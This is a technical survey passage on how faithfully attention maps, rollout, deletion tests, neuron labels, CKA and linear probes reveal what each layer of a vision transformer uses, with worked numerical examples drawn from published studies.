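An attention map shows where a head takes information from, but not what that information is. This is the most serious gap in the usual argument about layers. Two heads can have identical maps that highlight a cat's ear but different value matrices, so that one copies the ear's colour and the other copies something closer to "part of a cat". Whether a block handles textures or concepts depends on what its heads copy, which the map doesn't show.

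### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, addressed the mixing of tokens. Their method, attention rollout, traces each token back through all the earlier blocks to the original patches. It averages the heads of each block, mixes the result half and half with the identity matrix I to stand in for the residual connection, and multiplies the blocks together:

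Â = ½(A + I), R = Â₁₂ · … · Â₂ · Â₁

If both blocks of a two-token, two-block network have the attention rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), averaging each attention matrix with the identity gives the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). After two blocks, the first token's weight on itself is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and its weight on the other token is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

The accuracy of these shares depends on rollout's assumptions. Rollout gives every head the same importance and treats all value vectors as equally long. It leaves out the feed-forward steps and, because it doesn't take the class into account, produces the same map for "cat" and "dog". It also fixes the residual connection's share at one half in every block, whereas Raghu and colleagues found that the class token passes through the first half of a ViT mostly unchanged. If attention supplied only 5% of each update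 in the example, the other token's share after two blocks would be about 0.02 instead of 0.18.

Repeated multiplication also flattens the map. With twelve identical blocks instead of two, the shares in the example become 0.53 and 0.47, so the preference for the first token almost disappears. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) identifies this over-smoothing as a common failing of the method.

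According to Mondal and Jagtap, rollout agreed better with language models' predictions than raw attention did. That makes it a reasonable candidate for a map of the whole network, but it doesn't help much with comparing layers. A rollout map at block 10 combines the attention of the first ten blocks, so a change between block 9 and block 10 appears only as a small adjustment to the accumulated product.

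### The dispute over "attention is not explanation"

The argument about what attention weights explain began with text. In *Attention Is Not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and then use one attention step to weight the words. They found that the weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much a small change to the word affects the output. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones for the same text. According to Mondal and Jagtap, the attention moved to entirely different words and the prediction hardly changed.

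Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention Is Not Not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each text, and that no trained model had produced those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole adversarial models to match the original predictions with different attention weights. They also used the attention weights from both kinds of model as fixed word weights in a simpler network. The network did better with the original weights than with the adversarial ones, so the original weights held information about the task. On some of the datasets, a model with uniform weights did about as well as one with learned attention, so those datasets are poorly suited to testing whether attention explains a model's predictions.

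Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. If a prediction can have only one explanation, the existence of alternative attention weights rules out attention as that explanation. But several explanations can coexist if each only has to be a plausible account of how the model could have reached its answer.

The claim that block 10 uses the cat's face implies that the result would be different if the block had attended elsewhere, so plausibility isn't enough to support it. Jain and Wallace's experiment tests this implication, and a version for images would be easy to run. One could replace block 10's attention weights with uniform ones, leave the other eleven blocks unchanged, and check whether the "cat" score changes. Jain and Wallace's results don't apply directly to a ViT-Base, because their networks had a single attention step and a ViT-Base has 144 attention heads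 spread over twelve successive blocks.

### Removing the highlighted patches

Most tests on images alter the picture instead of the weights. In a deletion test, the researcher removes patches of the image in order of their brightness on the heat map, brightest first, and records the class score after each removal. If the map highlights what the network relies on, the score should fall quickly, which gives a small area under the score curve. An insertion test starts from an empty image and adds patches in the same order, so a good map should give a large area.

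Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, found a basic problem with cumulative removal. On one photograph of a bird, removing 30% of the pixels cut the network's confidence by more than 0.9, whether the pixels were ranked by an established method, by raw attention or at random. The test therefore could not measure whether the patches removed after that point mattered. On several standard measures, random heat maps did about as well as published methods and beat some of them.

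Their alternative divides the pixels into ten equal groups by brightness on the map and replaces one group at a time with the image's mean colour. For every pair of groups, it adds the difference in brightness if replacing the brighter group lowers confidence at least as much, and subtracts it otherwise. It then divides the sum by the total of the differences, which gives a score from −1 to 1. Suppose three groups have brightness 6, 3 and 1, and replacing them lowers confidence by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. The pairs contribute +3, +5 and −2, and dividing their sum by 10 gives a score of 0.6. Random maps scored near zero on all three datasets.

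On ImageNet, averaged over three vision transformers, four kinds of attention map scored as follows:

| Source of the map | Attention weights alone | Weights combined with class gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Last block | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| All blocks together | 0.25 | 0.46 |

Papers usually print the plain attention of the last block, which has the lowest score of the four. It still scores better than random, so it carries some information about which pixels matter. Using gradients, which measure how the class score responds to each weight, raises the score more than adding the other blocks does.

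The scores depend on how many groups the test divides the image into. With five groups, last-block attention scored 0.32, slightly above a gradient-based method called ATTCAT. With twenty groups, attention's score fell to 0.14 while ATTCAT's rose to 0.36. Replacing one group at a time can also miss important groups, a problem cumulative removal doesn't have. If two groups each show enough of the dog to identify it, replacing either one changes little, so both appear unimportant.

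A last-block map could score low and still accurately record where the class token read in block 12. The test removes pixels from the input, and by the last block the information from those pixels may have moved to other tokens. These tests measure how well a map identifies the pixels the network needed, but readers of layer-by-layer figures usually want to know whether the map accurately shows what the layer read.

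### What takes the place of a removed patch

Deleting part of an image means replacing its pixels with something else, and the network responds to the replacement. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) measured how much the choice of replacement matters for a ViT-based classifier of breast MRI scans. The study used three kinds of replacement, as well as attention masking, which leaves the pixels unchanged and stops the transformer from attending to the chosen patches. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, for a random deletion order and for the two best methods. Gradient rollout is rollout with class gradients added.

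| What happens to the patch | Random order | Gradient rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, far below the normal range | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| White, far above the normal range | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
| The scan's own minimum intensity | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

With black squares, the best methods were barely distinguishable from random order, presumably because the squares themselves disrupted the network. With attention masking, the same maps did far better than random. Someone who tested only with black squares would have concluded that none of the heat maps were worth much.

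Under attention masking, plain last-block attention scored 0.407 and plain rollout 0.413. Both were clearly better than random but worse than the class-specific methods in the table. To find out why, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the gradient-based maps over all three diagnoses, which removes the class information. Gradient rollout then scored 0.409 and Grad-CAM 0.475, so the advantage over plain attention came largely from class information. The classifier was right only 57% of the time on 116 test samples, and the rankings of the methods may not hold for stronger models. Last-block attention and rollout scored about the same here, whereas rollout did better in the comparison by Wu and colleagues.

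Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, found that changing what replaces deleted pixels can reverse a ranking of networks. They trained four kinds of network to recognise defect patterns on maps of semiconductor wafers. When they set deleted pixels to zero, a small ViT with attention rollout had a deletion score of 0.211, while three other networks with Grad-CAM had scores from 0.432 to 0.525. When they blurred the pixels instead, the order of the networks reversed. Zero is a sensible replacement for these images because it marks the area outside the wafer, but others are sensible too.

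They also applied the same black-box method to all four networks. It covers random parts of the image 4,000 times and averages the masks, weighted by the resulting class scores, without looking inside the network. With this method, every network scored about 0.1. This suggests that the earlier gap came from the heat-map methods, not the networks. It also means that rollout was far from the best available map even for the ViT.

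A vision transformer accepts any number of tokens, so researchers can remove a patch without putting artificial filling in its place. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) delete one of the 196 patch tokens, run the network on the rest and record the change in confidence. Repeating this for every token gives a map of each token's measured effect. They use it to find images where the tokens outside the object's bounding box have more influence than those inside, for instance because of a watermark.

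Deleting a patch's token can give direct evidence that the network uses that patch. Like any test that removes one thing at a time, though, it can miss a patch whose evidence is duplicated elsewhere. It also doesn't show which block uses the patch, because the token is missing from the whole network. Deleting the token just before block 10 would help narrow this down, since blocks 1 to 9 could still use it.

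### The case for filtered attention maps

Some researchers argue that attention is a good basis for explanation if it is processed first. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, start from rollout but keep the heads separate, because averaging them dilutes clear maps with flat ones. In each head, they keep only values that exceed the mean by a chosen number of standard deviations, and they give more weight to heads with higher peaks. A second version also uses class gradients.

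On photographs of Mexican buildings, the filter improved the deletion score from 0.345 to 0.323, and the class-specific version reached 0.282. On a dataset of crowded everyday scenes, the corresponding scores were almost the same, at 0.324, 0.323 and 0.321. On ImageNet, Ayyar and colleagues compared removing the brightest patches first with removing the dimmest first. The filtered maps scored 8.05, and a map that always highlights the centre scored 1.26. The filtered maps therefore reflect much more than photographers' tendency to put the object in the middle of the frame.

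They also compared the maps with records of where people looked. On the building photographs, the correlation rose from 0.41 for rollout to 0.45 with the filter and 0.49 with class gradients. They defend this measure by arguing that an explanation has to make sense to people. However, people asked about a building's style look at the building, so a map that highlights it will match their gaze whether or not the network depends on the building.

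Su and Luo change the map differently, multiplying each attention weight by the patch's value vector and by the gradient of the class score. This accounts for both the length and the direction of a contribution. They measure faithfulness as the area under the curve when the least important patches are removed first, minus the area when the most important are removed first. On ImageNet their method scored 0.38 and rollout 0.27. On photographs with objects of two classes the gap was much larger, 0.46 against 0.15, as expected, because rollout can't distinguish between the classes.

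Their choice of layers bears on the usual argument, because they leave out the first third of the blocks on the premise that class information concentrates later. They tested this on a ViT with 12 blocks:

| Blocks in the map | Overlap with the object | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0.284 | 0.475 |
| Last 8 | 0.370 | 0.463 |
| Last 4 | 0.209 | 0.457 |
| Last 1 | 0.149 | 0.350 |

Dropping the first four blocks made the map fit the object better, and Su and Luo take this as support for the view that early layers capture low-level features. But the map with all 12 blocks was slightly more faithful. If the early blocks added only noise, removing them should have raised faithfulness too. Because the drop is small, this is only weak evidence that the network's output depends on what those blocks attend to, but it is no evidence that the output doesn't depend on it. The map looks better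 without them because viewers expect it to outline the object.

Some work treats stability as a sign of faithfulness. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, reproduced a method that adds noise to an image and then removes it so that heat maps change less under attack. Their experiments broadly agreed with the original claims. But they point out that the original paper's formal definition of a "faithful" transformer emphasises stability alone, and they couldn't verify either of the two theorems they examined in its original form.

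Stability alone doesn't make a map useful, because a map that never changed would also be stable. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods and found that rollout was the most stable on ViT-Base. The brightest point of its map fell inside the box around the object in 64% of the images, while a random point would do so in 61%.

### High-norm tokens and registers

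Ayyar and colleagues' filter keeps unusually high values on the grounds that they are likely to be informative, while Khanna and colleagues, working with satellite images, cut them off as likely artifacts. Both can't be right about the same patches. The best evidence on what those patches do comes from *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023).

"Vision Transformers Need Registers" reports that DINOv2's attention maps often have a few very bright patches in plain background such as sky. The tokens at those patches had vectors roughly ten times as long as the others, and in the largest model they made up about 2% of all patch tokens. They appeared in the middle blocks, only in the larger models and only after training had run for a while. Models trained with class labels and models trained with captions had them too, so they aren't specific to one training method.

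Darcet and colleagues then used linear probes to test what these high-norm tokens contain. A probe recovered a patch's position in the image 42% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 23% of the time from a high-norm token. The high-norm tokens were also worse for reconstructing the patch's own pixels, but they held more information about the image as a whole. On photographs of aircraft, a classifier given a single ordinary patch token identified the aircraft model 17% of the time, compared with 79% for a single high-norm token and 87% for the class token.

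One interpretation is that the network finds patches that are redundant because they look like their neighbours, and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image. If so, a patch of sky is bright in a deep attention map because its token holds this information, rather than because of the sky itself.

They added a few extra tokens, called registers, to give the network somewhere else to store the summary. Registers belong to no patch, and the network discards them at the end. In networks trained with registers, the patch tokens no longer had the long vectors, and the attention maps were smooth. Song and colleagues now describe registers as a typical part of a vision transformer.

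The original remedy requires retraining the network from the start. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*. They traced the long vectors to a few neurons in the feed-forward steps of models without registers. While the trained network runs, their method moves those neurons' large activations from the patch tokens to one additional, untrained token. The attention maps became clean, and performance stayed about the same or improved slightly. The same trained weights can therefore produce a scattered or a clean map with hardly any difference in performance.

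Because the weights in a row sum to one, a few high-norm tokens can make a deep layer look unfocused. Suppose the class token gives 0.03 to each of 20 patches on a cat, 60% in all, and spreads the rest thinly over the background. If four background tokens then become high-norm and take 80% of the attention between them, the other weights shrink to about a fifth of their former values, and the cat's share falls to roughly 12%. The class token still gives a cat patch 13 times the weight of an ordinary background patch, and the four tokens may contain a lot of information about the cat. But a reader who saw four bright dots in the background would conclude that the layer was no longer using information about the cat.

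*When MLLMs Meet Compression Distortion* was probably right that a few bright patches in CLIP's final-layer attention can hold information about the whole image, and Khanna and colleagues were right that such patches spoil a map of where the object is. But a high weight doesn't prove that a patch summarizes the image, because a head could also attend to a token with a very short value vector so that it adds almost nothing, as BERT's heads do with the separator. Distinguishing the two cases requires examining the vectors or running an experiment that removes the token.

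High-norm tokens also interfere with the tests. If a researcher covers the patch of sky, the network can store its summary on another patch of sky, and the class score may not change. The map would then count as unfaithful under the deletion test, even though the network did use the token. This might be one reason why last-block attention scores poorly, but nobody in the comparisons above checked for it.

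Projections can be affected as well. When four of 196 patch tokens are ten times as long as the rest, they account for about 17% of the total length of the tokens averaged into the mean patch token. In a plot with one dot per patch, high-norm tokens from unrelated photographs could form their own island, which a reader might mistake for a visual concept such as "sky".

### Sanity checks for activation maps

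In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether activation maps depend at all on what the network has learned. In one check, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

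Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed when the upper layers were made random. Guided backpropagation, which produces crisp outlines, gave nearly the same picture as before. A simple edge detector produces similar outlines without a trained network, so a sharp outline of a bird may reflect only the edges in the photograph, not the network's recognition of a bird.

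The maps of Zagoruyko and Komodakis sum the absolute activations of a block over its channels. If we apply the first check by replacing every weight after block 3 with random numbers, the network's predictions become worthless, but the map of block 3 doesn't change, because its formula uses nothing from the later layers. The same is true of the raw attention map of block 3 in a ViT. Neither map can therefore show, by itself, that the network's answer depends on the regions the map highlights. Grad-CAM at block 3 would change, since its channel weights come from the class score.

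A method that fails the randomisation check, because its maps change little when the network's upper layers are randomised, is not necessarily wrong. Binder, Weber and colleagues showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023) that a channel with large activations tends to contribute strongly to the output even after the layers above it have been randomised. A correct map of the randomised network would therefore still partly resemble the original, so ranking methods by how much their maps change can mislead.

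Later tests checked whether the highlighted pixels matter. According to Poolpol and colleagues, Hooker and colleagues removed the most highlighted pixels, retrained the network on the altered images, and found that several heat-map methods did little better than choosing pixels at random. Other researchers then found that filling the gaps with a fixed colour can distort such results, which is also a problem in the deletion tests.

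Passing the original checks is also weak evidence that a map shows what a layer uses. For one of the convolutional networks that Jia and colleagues trained on wafer maps, Grad-CAM drew nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for all nine classes. For another, the blob was usually in a lower corner. Both networks had a balanced accuracy of about 90%. Such maps can pass the first check, which only requires them to change when the weights change, and still reveal nothing about the individual image. Their correlations with the location of the defects were 0.04 and 0.02, compared with 0.32 for rollout on the less accurate ViT. When the maps were overlaid on the wafers, the apparent differences between classes came mostly from the wafer pattern showing through the colours.

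How well Grad-CAM works also depends on the architecture. Nishankar and colleagues measured the share of the map's total brightness that fell inside the object's exact outline, which would be 0.18 for a random map. Both networks they compared have a final grid that a researcher can colour in the same way, but the share was 0.58 in the last layer of ResNet-50 and 0.27 in EfficientViT-B2, whose attention mechanism lets every position draw on the whole image. They attribute the lower share to features that vary less from place to place than those of other transformers. Once features have spread across the grid, as in a deep block of a ViT, the position of a bright square is a poor guide to the pixels it came from.

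## Measurements of each layer in its full feature space

Researchers can avoid the limits of attention maps and UMAP plots by measuring the feature vectors in all their dimensions. They can train a classifier on a layer's features, check whether neighbouring images share a class, compare one layer's features with another's, or find which images each component of the feature vectors responds to. Shallow and deep layers differ by all of these measures, but the depth at which the change seems to happen depends on the measure.

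### Linear probes

A linear probe scores an image for each class c with a weighted sum of the numbers in its feature f:

s(c) = w(c) · f + b(c)

The probe predicts the class with the highest score. The researcher fits the weights w and the constants b on some labelled images and measures the accuracy on others. Low accuracy means only that this probe, with this many training examples, failed to identify the class from the layer's features.

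In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) trained probes on ResNet-152, a convolutional network with about 150 layers, and on the class token of a ViT with 24 blocks. Doimo fitted the probes on five-sixths of a set of 90,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 classes and tested them on the rest. In both networks, accuracy rose almost in a straight line with depth. In the ViT, it levelled off around block 18. Accuracy on the easier task of telling animals from objects levelled off earlier, around block 11.

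The class becomes easier to decode with depth, as is usually argued, but the improvement is gradual and starts early. These curves show no sign of a point where low-level layers end and class-level layers begin.

### Why a good probe and a mixed plot can come from the same layer

Suppose a layer's feature vector for each image has 768 numbers. The vectors for cats scatter around one average and those for dogs around another, 4 units away. Within each class, the numbers vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1.

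The best linear rule projects each image onto the line joining the two averages and divides that line at its midpoint, 2 units from each average. It mistakes a cat for a dog only if random variation moves the cat more than two standard deviations toward the dog average, so it is right about 97.7% of the time.

Distances between images also include the variation in all the other directions. The mean squared distance between two cats is 2 × 768 = 1,536, because the difference between two independent numbers with variance 1 has variance 2. Between a cat and a dog it is 1,536 + 4² = 1,552. Individual squared distances vary around these means with a standard deviation of about 78, five times the difference between the means. The silhouette score would be about 0.005, which is normally read as no separation.

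In a rough calculation for 5,000 images split equally between two classes, about a third of an image's 15 nearest neighbours would belong to the other class. A neighbour-based plot may therefore look mixed even though a linear rule misclassifies fewer than 3% of images.

A probe needs many examples to learn the right direction. If it uses the line between class averages computed from ten training images each, random variation in those averages outweighs the true difference between the classes, and accuracy falls to about 73%. With 1,000 images per class, it is about 97%. Raghu and colleagues trained their probes on ten images per class, so some of their low scores may come from the small training sets.

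Trained networks can show a similar gap. Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, made t-SNE plots and fitted probes at the same depths of a convolutional network for CIFAR-10. The probes' accuracy on test images rose up to layer 30 and improved little afterwards. But in the t-SNE plots, the groups were only starting to form at layer 30 and still overlapped a lot. Cats and dogs were still connected at layer 56, and the ten classes were not all well separated until layer 60, which gives the network's class scores. Someone who saw only the plots would conclude that most of the sorting happens between layers 30 and 60, where probe accuracy rose very little.

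A distinction can also disappear from the plots in deeper layers. In Hoyt and Owen's plots of their second network, a ResNet-50 for pictures of clothing, bags formed two separate islands up to layer 49, one for bags with a strap well above the body and one for clutches and satchels. By the last blocks the islands had merged. Training doesn't reward the network for telling the two kinds of bag apart, so the deep features may have lost the distinction. Or they may have kept it along a direction that no longer affects which images are neighbours. A probe trained to tell the two kinds apart from the deep features could show which happened.

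### Agreement among nearest neighbours

Neighbour agreement is the share of an image's k nearest neighbours in the full feature space that share its class. It measures how the features are arranged, without a layout step. Doimo used k = 30. With 300 classes, the agreement expected by chance is about 0.3%.

In ResNet-152, agreement was still about 10% at layer 142, then rose to roughly 20% at layer 145, 50% at layer 148 and 83% at the output, so most of the rearrangement took place in the last ten or so layers. The probes had been improving steadily long before that. In UMAP plots of this network, the classes would probably look mixed for most of its depth and then separate suddenly, and a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that class information first appeared in those last layers.

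The ViT changed more gradually. By about block 12, about 40% of an image's 30 nearest neighbours shared its class, more than a hundred times the chance level. But the clusters in that part of the network matched the classes poorly. Doimo defined clusters as dense regions separated by sparser ones, and compared them with the classes using the adjusted Rand index. This index measures how often a pair of images is grouped the same way, together or apart, in both the clusters and the classes. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random clusters.

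Both results can be true because they concern different scales. Many photographs had several others of their own class nearby, but tens of thousands of photographs lay in one large region of mixed content, with no sparse gaps around the individual classes. The claim that block 12 arranges its features by class is therefore partly true for immediate neighbours but mostly false for clusters. *HOLE* covers all scales by linking any two images closer than a given radius, increasing the radius step by step, and recording when groups merge and which classes they contain.

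Doimo's clusters also progressed from coarse groups to single classes, which the contrast between "low-level" and "class-level" leaves out. ResNet-152's input fell into two main clusters, light and dark pictures, which had disappeared by layer 34. At layer 97 two new clusters appeared, one mostly of animals and one mostly of objects, and at layer 142 they still held 97% of the images. By layer 148 there were clusters of insects, birds, ships and buildings, and by the end there was roughly one cluster per class. According to *HOLE*, Alsallakh and colleagues found a similar progression by studying which classes networks confuse.

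Layer 34 would be poorly suited to a neighbour-based plot, because one image was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 photographs. Hubs like this were mostly very simple pictures, such as a dot or blob on an almost uniform background. Bergam and colleagues had to construct an extra point to hide two clusters from t-SNE, but here a trained network produced hubs from ordinary photographs. Doimo and colleagues did not test how these hubs affect a plot.

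The high agreement in the last layers might be lower for new photographs. ImageNet's standard validation set has only 50 photographs per class, so most of a sample of 300 per class must come from the training set, and the network may group those images by label more tightly than new ones. The same caution applies to the probe results, because Doimo tested the probes on photographs from the same sample.

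iGPT is a transformer trained to generate images without class labels, so memorised labels can't explain its results. Its neighbour agreement reached 35% at layer 20, close to the 37% at the output of AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier. Agreement in iGPT then fell to zero by the end of the network. Its deepest layers help predict pixels, and the features in its middle layers are the most closely arranged by class.

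### Similarity between layers

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the features of two layers for the same images. Let X have one row per image and one column per number in the first layer's features, and let Y be the same for the second layer. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. An equivalent procedure is to make a table for each layer of how similar every image is to every other, and then measure how well the two tables match. The result is 1 if one layer is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other. The formula uses no class labels.

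Using CKA, Raghu and colleagues found in 2021 that the layers of a ViT are much more uniform than those of a ResNet, with strong similarity even between shallow and deep layers. Later papers often cite this as evidence that vision transformers lack the clear stages of convolutional networks. Some uniformity is expected because each block's output contains everything that the earlier blocks added.

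Uniform CKA doesn't mean that the class is equally easy to read everywhere, however. In the example with cats and dogs, the variance is 5 along the line between the class averages and 1 in each of the other 767 directions. Suppose that a second layer is an exact copy of the first except that this one direction is missing. With a large, balanced sample, the CKA between the two layers is

767 / √(792 × 767) ≈ 0.98

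The two layers are almost identical by CKA, but the best linear classifier gets 97.7% right in the first and 50% in the second. CKA gives most weight to whatever varies most between images, and the class may account for only a small part of that variation. The similarity of a ViT's layers by CKA is therefore compatible with a steady rise in probe accuracy.

Layers can also be compared by how many of each image's nearest neighbours they share. In ResNet-152, Doimo found that consecutive layers between 10 and 142 shared about 95% of each image's 30 nearest neighbours, and that half of the neighbours changed over 20 to 30 layers. After layer 142, the overlap dropped to 55% in a single step. This measure is more closely related to a UMAP plot because both start from lists of neighbours.

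### Labels for neurons and features

Probes test for classes that the researcher chose in advance. Labelling studies instead examine the individual numbers in a layer's features, often called neurons, to find what kind of picture makes each one large. These studies address the usual argument most directly because they can identify colours and textures as well as classes.

In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled the neurons of four 12-block ViTs, each trained in a different way, and a ResNet-50. They ran 113,305 images through each network and recorded which images activated each neuron most. They then used an automatic method based on CLIP to choose the best description of those images from 20,000 common English words. Finally, they sorted the labels into categories such as colours, textures and materials, and objects and machines.

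In the first block of all four ViTs, colours were the largest category. In the ViT trained on class labels, 19 neurons in that block were labelled "green". Textures and materials were common in the early and middle blocks. Objects, animals and plants dominated the late blocks, and colours had almost vanished by the last one. The number of different labels per block started below 100 and roughly doubled. ResNet-50 showed the same general order. This is good evidence that vision transformers progress from simple to complex features even though their architecture does not force them to.

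The labels cover only part of each layer. Dorszewski and colleagues kept only neurons whose label matched better than the block's average, which left about 310 to 330 out of 768. No common English word describes a neuron that responds to edges at 40 degrees, so it would either be excluded or get a misleading label.

The method also labels the output of the feed-forward step, which the block adds to the running total. Colour can stay in the tokens long after the blocks stop adding it. Dorszewski and colleagues cite Fel and colleagues, who found that residual connections in convolutional networks carried simple concepts forward, so they remained available throughout the network.

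Block 1 could also contain information about elephants without having an "elephant" neuron. In the example with 768 dimensions, the difference of 4 units between cats and dogs could be spread evenly over all the neurons. Each neuron's averages for the two classes would then differ by only 4/√768 ≈ 0.14 standard deviations, and a rule that used one neuron would be right about 53% of the time. No neuron would be labeled "cat", even though a rule that used all of them would identify cats very well.

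*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) studies directions in the feature space instead of single neurons. It finds them with sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions and rewrite each token as a sum of a few of them. The study covers a ViT trained on class labels, CLIP and DINOv2. People annotated 200 directions per layer, about 6,600 in all. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 non-experts found these directions easier to interpret than neurons at every depth.

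The annotations show a similar order, from colours and lines to parts of objects and whole objects. In one example, a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the most important directions respond to green in layers 0 to 5, round shapes in layer 6, round fruit in layer 8 and specifically Granny Smith apples from layer 9 onwards.

This study relied on people and the other on words chosen by CLIP, so a fault in either method is unlikely to explain the whole order. The boundaries are not sharp, though. One direction in layer 5 responds to the foreheads of many different animals, which is not really a low-level property. The annotators also found the middle layers, where one would look for a transition, the hardest to interpret.

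### When an earlier layer works better than the last

Several studies from 2026 found that the last layer is not always the best one to probe, so class information does not always become easier to read with depth.

Di Salvo, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Vertical Fusion*, trained a separate probe on the class token of each of the 12 blocks of a DINOv2 model, for 16 datasets. The probes were small neural networks, which can extract more information than linear probes can. Depending on the dataset, 18% to 76% of the images that the last block's probe misclassified were classified correctly by at least one of the 11 earlier probes. The researchers conclude that earlier blocks often hold information that the last one fails to provide.

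This count is generous because it includes every case in which at least one of 11 probes is right, even if the others are wrong. If 11 probes guessed independently at random among ten classes, at least one would be right 1 − 0.9¹¹ ≈ 69% of the time. The reported shares were 67% for CIFAR-10 and 76% for MNIST, which both have ten classes. Real probes are far more accurate than random guessing and tend to make the same mistakes, so the comparison isn't exact, but high shares on such datasets are weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

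The lowest share, 18% on ImageNet, is more convincing because 11 random guesses among 1,000 classes would recover only about 1% of the mistakes. Most of the recovered mistakes came from probes on blocks near the last one. Of the last block's 10,971 mistakes, the probe on block 11 corrected 1,356 and the one on block 10 corrected 748. The probes on the first six blocks each corrected 15 or fewer, about as many as one random guess per photograph would. These results are consistent with accuracy that rises with depth and is nearly equal across the last few blocks, whose probes misclassify slightly different photographs.

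Di Salvo and colleagues also trained a model that combines the blocks without information about which one is right. On average across the datasets, it closed 45% of the gap between the best single block and the generous count, so some of the recoverable information is usable in practice.

Which layer gives the best probe results also depends on how closely the new images match the network's training images. Odonnat and colleagues tested an 86-million-parameter ViT on 11 datasets and found that probes on the last blocks did worse the more the photographs differed from the training data, for example because of added noise. When they retrained the network on each dataset and probed it again, the last layer did best. Deep layers seem to specialise in the images and classes they were trained on, so "class-level" has to mean the classes that the network learned.

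Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) extended the work to 15 vision models and 18 datasets, with nearly 90,000 probes, in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. They probed the average of the patch tokens at the same eight places in each block. The table gives the accuracy at the last block's output for four models with 307 million parameters. The number in brackets is how many percentage points higher the accuracy is at the best place in the best block.

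| Model | CIFAR-10 photographs | Sketches | Quickdraw doodles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT trained on class labels | 94.9 (+1.2) | 45.1 (+7.3) | 43.5 (+4.1) |
| DINOv2 | 99.0 (+0.1) | 73.9 (+2.8) | 59.6 (+8.4) |
| DINOv3 | 98.8 (+0.1) | 77.4 (+1.4) | 61.0 (+7.0) |
| AIMv2 | 98.1 (+0.3) | 79.4 (+1.0) | 60.7 (+6.9) |

The gains were small on ordinary photographs but often large on drawings. Across all 18 datasets, the gain rose with the dataset's difficulty (rank correlation 0.87). As the researchers corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs more severely, the best block moved towards the input. They chose the best place by its accuracy on the test images, so the gains are upper limits.

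Linear probes worked best on the wide middle of the feed-forward step, just after its nonlinear function, in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset. The block's output, which most plots use, was best in 5.9%. The wide middle may do better because it usually has four times as many numbers as the block's output, which gives a linear probe four times as many weights.

In the smaller study, the point after the nonlinear function was also best on seven of 11 datasets, but only in the intermediate blocks. In the last blocks, accuracy at that point fell sharply when the images differed strongly from the training data. In the larger study, the last block was most often the best one at that same point. One difference is that the smaller study probed the class token and the larger one the patch tokens. So even with probes, a result such as "the class is easiest to read at block 8" applies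 to one kind of token, one place in the block and one set of images.

On eight of the 11 datasets in Odonnat and colleagues' smaller study, the end of the feed-forward step gave the lowest probe accuracy of the eight places tested. Dorszewski and colleagues took their neurons from that place, so a layer's neuron labels may understate what a reader could recover from the block's full output.

### What a probe adds by itself

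A probe is a trained classifier, so its accuracy may partly reflect what the probe itself has learned to compute. A probe as powerful as a whole image classifier could recover the class from the raw pixels, which would show only that the pixels contain enough information to identify it. Linear probes reduce this problem but don't remove it. When each image's feature vector has about as many numbers as there are training images, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones. In Hoyt and Owen's CIFAR-10 network, the probes' accuracy on their training images reached 100% by layer 18, but only accuracy on test images is evidence about the layer.

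Hewitt and Liang proposed a further check for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe that does well on the real task and badly on this control task gives better evidence about the features than one that does well on both.

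The random-label control suits any image dataset in which the same object appears many times. In the shoe scans of Niu and colleagues, a researcher could give each wearer a random label instead of the recorded sex. If a probe predicted these labels for test shoes almost as well as it predicted sex, it would be recognising pairs of shoes. In a dataset of unrelated photographs, no object recurs, so any probe trained on random labels would score at chance on new images. For such datasets, it is more useful to run the same probe on raw pixels and on an untrained copy of the network.

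None of these controls shows that the network uses the information the probe decodes, since the direction the probe found may have no effect on the later blocks.

### Removing information from a layer

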